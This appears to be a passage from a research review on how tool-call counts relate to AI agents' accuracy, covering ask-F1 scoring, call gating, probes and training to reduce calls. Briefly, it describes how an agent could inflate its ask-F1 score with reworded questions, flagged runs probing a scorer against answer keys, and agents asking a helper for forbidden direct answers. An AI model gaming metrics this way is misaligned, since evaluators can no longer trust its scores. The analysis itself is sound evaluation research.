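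The agent can ask questions of a helper, which is a simulated human. If a question targets a blocker, the helper returns the missing detail. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". For example, an agent that asks how many seconds count as "quick" should get a number, but one that asks for the finished database query should get nothing useful.

Let P be the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and R the share of blockers it resolves. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

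Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The first row below is a case from Trinh and colleagues, and the others are invented for comparison. All three tasks have five blockers.

| Questions | On target | Blockers resolved | P | R | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |

The harmonic mean stays low if either share is low, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything or by asking one safe question. But it can still raise its score by rewording questions about blockers it has already resolved, because these count as on target. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with eight questions, half of them on target, scores 61.5%. If it then asks eight reworded versions of the questions that worked, it learns nothing new, but P, the on-target share, rises from 50% to 75% and its score rises to 77.4%.

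The next table gives the results for the database tasks. A model completed a task if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Completed with all details supplied | Completed when it had to ask | R | P | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
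| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

All four agents could do most of the tasks once they had the details, so their main difficulty was finding out what was missing. An agent often had to use other tools before it could ask a good question. Claude resolved 61% of the blockers when it had access to the database and its documentation, but only 11% without them. Reducing every kind of tool call would therefore have made its questions worse.

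The table also allows a rough estimate of how many questions each model asked per task. Tasks had 3.8 blockers on average, so if each relevant question resolved a different blocker, a model asked about 3.8R / P questions. That is about 1.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.6 for GPT-5.4, 4.3 for Claude and 6.3 for Gemini. The two models that asked most also completed the most tasks, although Gemini asked more than Claude and did slightly worse. Four models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the design favors a positive one because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass.

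No benchmark appears to have both a helper that withholds the solution and a reported negative correlation between call count and accuracy across models. *HiL-Bench* has such a helper but does not report a correlation, and *MT-InfoSeek* reports a positive correlation that concerns sufficiency. The idea that direct-answer queries contribute to the negative pattern therefore rests on separate studies, some showing agents asking for the answer or fixating on one guess, and others showing long runs that fail.

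### Is it rational to ask for the answer first?

One reply to all this is that asking for the answer is sensible when it costs little and sometimes works. Suppose that the agent would otherwise need n narrow queries, and that a direct request has probability q of producing an answer it can recognize as correct. The request costs one call and saves n calls if it works, so it reduces the expected number of calls when

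q > 1/n.

If the alternative is four narrow queries, a one-in-four chance is enough to break even.

A helper with a rule against direct answers may still give them. In the check of 100 queries to VISTA's helper, the published error rates imply that it answered about 11 of the 29 it should have refused. Those queries broke the rule in various ways, and the replies may have been wrong, but an agent had some reason to try a forbidden question once.

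The inequality no longer holds if the agent cannot recognize a wrong answer. The agent then has to compare the accuracy of the helper's answer with that of its own reasoning. In VisualNoiseQA, Nguyen and colleagues chose questions on which the helper's answer was usually wrong. They also ran a small test with a stronger vision model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on questions that had been difficult for the weaker helper. On cultural knowledge, Gemini's direct answers were right 85.2% of the time, while Qwen3.5-122B was right 81.0% of the time after questioning it. On charts, Gemini's direct answers were right 37.8% of the time, and questioning it raised accuracy to 68.6%. Forwarding the question was at least as good for cultural knowledge and much worse for charts, and an agent new to the helper might not know which result to expect.

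An irrelevant first query also does little damage if the agent follows it with a relevant one. For 12 of 14 models tested on Huang and colleagues' logic problems, runs that did this collected enough facts nearly as often as runs that began well, with a difference of at most five points.

The case for asking for the answer is much weaker after a refusal. If the helper follows a fixed rule, a second request for the same thing has a lower q than the first, which gives the agent a reason to split the task. Agents that ask for the answer may not have weighed the odds, since a study by You and colleagues found that models often paid for an expert even when doing so guaranteed a loss. The search agents studied by Chandradevan and colleagues also differed widely in whether they changed their behavior after a refusal.

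Agents do not always ask a helper for the answer when they can. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents built prediction programs and could have a tool score their work against the correct answers. They could have searched for the answers by making small changes and checking the score each time, instead of improving their method. The researchers flagged a run if it used the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeated checks came after edits with no code run in between. Only 210 of 4,800 runs were flagged, although the longest made 111 checks. Excluding the flagged runs lowered one model's overall score from 0.923 to 0.922 and another's from 0.889 to 0.878.

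## What happens to accuracy when calls are added or removed

An experiment that adds or removes tool calls can show whether the calls cause wrong answers or merely accompany them, which a correlation cannot. If removing calls leaves an agent's accuracy unchanged, those calls were unnecessary. If accuracy rises, the calls were harmful, and if it falls, the agent needed them.

In practice, these results are harder to interpret, partly because an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose blocking some calls turns 10 of 100 answers from wrong to right and another 10 from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, even though blocking the calls changed whether 20 answers were correct.

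Few ways of adding or removing tool calls change only the number of calls. A prompt, a training run or a program that blocks calls may also change how the agent reasons. Even offering a tool can change its reasoning, as with the unneeded tools that Paturi and colleagues tested. Comparing an agent with and without tools therefore measures more than the effect of its calls.

### Before and after a single call

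*ToolGate* comes closest to measuring calls one at a time. Its agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, answered multiple-choice questions about pictures and could call six tools, including ones to read text, find objects and crop the picture. The researchers recorded the letter of the agent's current answer before and after each call, without affecting the run.

Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong choice into a right one and 9.9% turned a right choice into a wrong one. The other 78.3% made no immediate difference.

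On balance, the calls helped slightly, with a net gain of 1.9 percentage points per call, or about five points per question at the agent's average of 2.73 calls. The two rates are close partly because an agent that is usually right has more right answers that a call can spoil. If it was right before 60% of its calls, for instance, the calls corrected about 30% of its wrong choices and spoiled about 17% of its right ones.

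Some of the changes were probably due to chance. When an agent is nearly equally likely to choose either of two options, almost any new text could change its choice, which would produce corrections and errors at similar rates. The experiment had no control that replaced the tool's result with irrelevant text, which would have shown how often this happens.

Misleading tool results cause some of the errors. An automatic judge identified 309 calls in which the tool's result was wrong and the agent's earlier choice was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer after 43 of these calls (14%). The judge was unreliable, since two runs disagreed on 35% of cases.

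A more controlled test showed a model pictures that contained a certain object, along with a written message saying whether a detector had found it. When the message said the detector had found the object, the model gave an average probability of 0.99 that the object was visible. When the message falsely said the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.14. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised the average only to 0.46.

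### Blocking calls before they run

*ToolGate* also presents a gate that decides whether each proposed call should run. The gate is a simple statistical classifier that takes the text of the run so far and the proposed call as input. It was trained to recognize calls that turn a wrong choice into a right one in a run that ends correctly. If the gate blocks a call, the agent receives a fixed message and continues.

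| Model | Gate trained on | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No gate | 70.8% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Other question sets | 71.2% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | The test benchmarks | 72.5% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No gate | 75.2% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Other question sets | 75.3% | 0.20 |

Most of the blocked calls were unnecessary. With a stricter gate, the larger model made one call per twenty questions, and its accuracy fell by less than one point.

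This seems to conflict with the five-point gain that the single-letter answers imply. The results probably differ because those answers allowed no time for reasoning, while an agent whose call is blocked can still study the picture and think before it answers.

The evidence that the calls did harm is weaker. It rests on the 1.7-point gain in the third row, which may be inflated. For three of the five benchmarks, that row's gate was trained on exactly as many runs as the benchmark has questions, so its training runs probably included the questions it was tested on. The same kind of training lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

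A gate given only the name of the tool the agent was about to call reached 72.1% accuracy with 1.34 calls per question. Many of the wasted calls therefore came from particular tools and could be identified without examining the run closely.

Prompts worked less well than the gate. Telling the 30B agent to use tools sparingly reduced its calls only from 2.73 to 2.40 and lowered accuracy by one point. Asking it to judge whether each call was worthwhile more than doubled its calls, to 5.88, and accuracy fell to 60.0%. Both the extra calls and the disruption of having to judge them may have contributed to that drop.

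### Tools that return a black square

The agent in the previous experiment could answer most questions by looking at the whole picture. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions where this rarely works, because the answer depends on a tiny detail such as a distant shop sign. In 99% of the questions, the detail fills at most 1% of the picture. The only tool crops the picture to a chosen region. Each model answered without the tool, with it, and with a version that returned black images of the same size.

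The table gives results for five of the models. A question counts as gained if the model got it wrong without the tool and right with it, and as lost if the reverse happened.

| Model | No tool | Black crops | Real crops | Gained | Lost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% | 129 | 15 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 13.3% | 48.0% | 111 | 11 | 3.9 |
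| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% | 75 | 20 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.4% | 63 | 16 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 26 | 17 | 1.6 |

Real crops raised the accuracy of all nine models, so the models needed their calls on these questions. But with the crops, the models also got a surprising share of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the tool. Qwen3-VL-235B missed 17 of about 25 such questions. Many of its original right answers may have been lucky guesses, and it could also have missed those questions on a second attempt without the tool.

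Uninformative tool calls seem to lower accuracy slightly. With black crops, which supply no information, eight of the nine models scored lower than with no tool, and the average difference across the nine was 3.1 points. The black-crop scores come from single runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

On HR-Bench, another set of questions about detailed pictures, black crops lowered some models' accuracy much more. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% when given the whole picture followed by black crops, and 47.5% when given only the question. Two other models also scored lower with the picture and black crops than with the question alone, but by smaller margins. The models may have treated the black squares as evidence that there was nothing to see, or may have failed to reach an answer.

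The published averages in *VisualNeedle* also show that a correlation across models is a poor guide to a tool's value. The Spearman correlation between calls per question and accuracy is only 0.07, yet all nine models did better with the tool than without it. GPT-5.4 called the tool three times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained far fewer correct answers from it.

### Cutting calls by prompt and by probe

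Prompting an agent to make fewer tool calls removes needed calls almost as readily as unneeded ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compares such prompts with a method that reads the model's internal state, on tasks that include arithmetic, looking up facts and predicting what a program will print.

The method works in three steps:

1. The researchers had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed.
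2. They trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict this label from the model's internal activity just before it starts to reply.
3. On new tasks, the program uses the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply. The sentence states either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model carries on from there.

Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The next table shows the average change in accuracy and calls per task across six models, compared with a neutral prompt.

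| Method | Easy: accuracy, calls | Medium: accuracy, calls | Hard: accuracy, calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: tools are expensive | −6.3 points, −0.55 | −7.9 points, −0.47 | −11.1 points, −0.35 |
| Prompt: do not use tools | −18.1 points, −0.72 | −26.7 points, −0.72 | −41.4 points, −0.69 |
| Probe | −1.1 points, −0.66 | −3.4 points, −0.54 | −0.8 points, −0.24 |

The first prompt and the probe removed about the same number of calls overall, but accuracy fell by 8.4 points with the prompt and 1.7 with the probe. The prompt therefore removed many calls that the models needed, while the probe removed mostly unnecessary ones.

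The averages hide large differences between models. With the probe, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B both made about a third fewer calls, but accuracy rose from 83.1% to 88.3% for the 70B model and fell from 79.5% to 69.7% for the 8B model.

The opening sentence about solving the task directly may also affect accuracy independently of the number of calls. In a second set of 450 tasks, each with three dependent steps, Qwen3-1.7B made 1,180 calls under the neutral prompt and got 21.2% right. Forbidding tools cut this to 108 calls and raised accuracy to 26.7%. The probe, at its strictest setting, cut it to 85 calls and raised accuracy to 59.2%. The two methods left almost the same number of calls, so something else must explain the extra 32.5 points. The opening sentence may have led the model to work through the steps. Asking the model to reason before deciding whether to call also raised accuracy,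 to as much as 60.6%.

The researchers also tried the method on ordinary search questions, retraining the probes for each set. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B made half as many searches, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. With only 250 questions, this increase could easily be chance, and the researchers picked the best of several probe settings after seeing the results. Still, accuracy didn't drop with half as many searches, which suggests that many of them had been unnecessary.

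### Correcting a bias toward calling

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) also intervened inside the model, in a paper with the same title as Wu and colleagues', *To Call or Not to Call*. They used the When2Call benchmark, in which only some requests require a call. For instance, if a user asks to play music on Spotify without naming a song or a device, the model should ask for the missing details. Qwen3.5-9B made a call in 96% of the cases that required one but made no call in only 38% of those that didn't.

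The researchers looked for internal features that are active when a model calls a tool, and for others that are active when it asks for more information. Let m be the average activity of the first set minus that of the second. They fitted the probability of a call as

P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βm + β₀)).

If β₀ were zero, the model would be equally likely to make a call or not when the two sets were equally active (m = 0). All six models tested had a positive β₀, so a call was more likely than not at that point. For Qwen3.5-4B, its fitted probability was 0.89.

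Shi and colleagues interpret β₀ as a built-in bias toward calling tools. But the two sets contain different features, whose activity may not be on comparable scales, so an unbiased model might not be equally likely to call or not call at m = 0. To cancel the offset, they changed the model's internal activity by an amount meant to shift m by −β₀/β. The test of this correction does not depend on interpreting β₀ as a bias.

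With this change, Qwen3.5-9B held back correctly in 55% of cases instead of 38%, while its rate of correct calls fell from 96% to 92%. Its overall accuracy rose from 69.9% to 75.0%. The two Gemma models did not improve, and the smaller one got worse. A prompt that told models to ask first when details were missing was much less selective. With it, Ministral-3-8B held back correctly in 87% of cases instead of 42%, but its rate of correct calls fell from 92% to 36%.

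Accuracy here means deciding correctly, in a single turn, whether to call a tool. The experiment shows that researchers can remove many mistaken calls while losing few correct ones, but it does not measure whether agents then finish more tasks correctly.

### Deleting failed calls

Failed calls could reduce accuracy by staying in the record, or by using up turns while the agent tries to repair them. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare these two effects. In its starting data, Qwen3-8B used Python to attempt competition mathematics problems. Wrong attempts contained 14.6 failed calls on average and correct attempts contained 2.0, although the medians were much closer, at 4 and 1.

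Their program intervenes in three ways:

1. When the model has corrected a failed call, the program deletes the failed versions and their error messages from the record.
2. If the model has not corrected the call within two further turns, the program deletes all of these attempts and lets the model try again from the point before the error.
3. After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to reason without Python for a while.

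The table shows the effect of adding these measures one at a time on AIME 2024.

| Measures in use | Accuracy | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 7.7 |
| Deleting corrected errors | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Also restarting | 69.6% | 4.9 |
| Also suspending Python | 72.7% | 4.2 |

The first measure best tests whether leaving failed calls in the record lowers accuracy, because it hardly changes the number of calls. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on this set of problems and by about one point on each of two others. Li and colleagues saw a similar gain of about two points when they deleted unanswerable questions from a simulated doctor's conversations.

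Most of the improvement came from getting the model out of dead ends. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 50 turns. Without the program, at least 5% of attempts reached 50 calls, and some ended without an answer. With all three measures, 95% of attempts needed at most ten calls. A fresh start may help more than a warning, since Yang and colleagues' coding agents fixed hardly any more bugs when told they were repeating themselves.

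Accuracy can improve even when a model makes more calls. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 60.4% to 66.4% while its calls rose from 4.0 to 4.4 per attempt. ReTool-32B also gained about one point on the hardest set while making more calls. Abandoning a failed approach seems to help, even if the new one takes extra calls.

### Training agents to call less

An early attempt to train agents out of unnecessary calls is Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*. They define the *tool overuse rate* as

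O = αβ,

where α is the share of questions a model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can solve 80% of the questions alone and calls a tool on 70% of those, its overuse rate is 56%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was over 50%. The rate counts wasted and harmful calls alike.

The researchers had GPT-4o break more than 3,000 questions into steps, label whether each step needed a tool, and justify each label. They then trained five models on the results. Tool use fell by 24% and performance rose by over 37%. The models had also learned from worked solutions to similar questions, so the gain cannot be attributed to fewer calls. On GSM8K and another dataset, neither used in training, the models kept their accuracy with about a fifth of the calls. This is better evidence that most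 of the earlier calls were unnecessary, though improved reasoning could have made up for losing some useful ones.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, report a much larger reduction. Their agent, Metis, developed at the Chinese company Alibaba, answers questions about pictures and can run code or search for text and images. They trained it by reinforcement learning with two separate signals. One rewards correct answers in the usual way. The other gives a correct attempt with T calls a reward of

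1 / (T + 1)

and compares it only with other correct attempts at the same question. Suppose that three correct attempts make 0, 1 and 3 calls. Their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.58, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the other two less likely. Wrong attempts play no part in this comparison, which means the agent cannot earn the reward by giving a quick wrong answer.

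Zeng and colleagues subtracted a small amount per call from the reward for correct answers, and their models made far fewer calls with little or no loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues' claim that a single combined reward cannot work is therefore too strong. They argue that a small penalty for calls gets lost among the differences in correctness and that a large one suppresses necessary calls.

Yan and colleagues' headline result is that tool use fell from 98% with ordinary training to 2% with the new method. They give these figures as an example, not an average, and describe them in one place as covering all tool calls and in another as covering redundant ones.

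They also varied the weight on the second signal. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 75.4% with a weight of zero, 76.5% at 0.10, 77.7% at 0.15 and 75.8% at 0.20. This pattern would make sense if a moderate weight removed harmful calls and a heavy one also removed necessary calls, but the comparison doesn't include call counts for each weight, so it can't confirm this. The differences are also small. On one benchmark with 191 questions, the gain of 2.4 points is about five questions. The best result is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared the weights on the same benchmarks they used to test Metis.

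### Making agents ask more

An experiment can also add calls, preferably by fixing their number in advance so that the agent doesn't decide when to stop. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, had models play doctors who questioned simulated patients based on real medical records, with 2,500 cases from a Chinese hospital and 2,500 from intensive care in the United States. After either 10 or 20 questions, the doctor ranked the most likely diseases.

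No model improved significantly with 20 questions, and many did worse. The best agent was the researchers' own, which had additional components trained on medical records. It put the right disease first in 50% of the Chinese cases after 10 questions and in 51% after 20. In the American cases, the figures were 31% and 32%. With this many cases, the test would probably have detected a gain of a few points.

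Sun and colleagues suggest that long conversations make models more likely to invent things. The patients may also have had little more to tell. In another test, DeepSeek R1 questioned patients after receiving a list of ten possible diseases that included the right one. It diagnosed 43% of the American cases correctly, compared with 38% when it read the complete record without the list. The list narrows the possible answers, but it also helps the model choose what to ask. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may make better use of extra questions.

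More calls help when an agent has been making too few. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches available to o4-mini, its accuracy on answerable questions improved until about seven searches. On the three-step tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the probe led two Llama models to make more calls than they did under the neutral prompt. Llama-3.3-70B went from 985 calls to 1,789 on the 450 tasks, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1,005 calls to 1,361, and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%.

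The additional calls explain only part of these gains. At the probe's strictest setting, Llama-3.1-8B made 1,047 calls, barely more than under the neutral prompt, and reached 54.3% accuracy. About 14 points of its 20-point gain therefore came with almost no increase in calls, either because the model was calling tools on the right tasks or because the opening sentence improved its reasoning.
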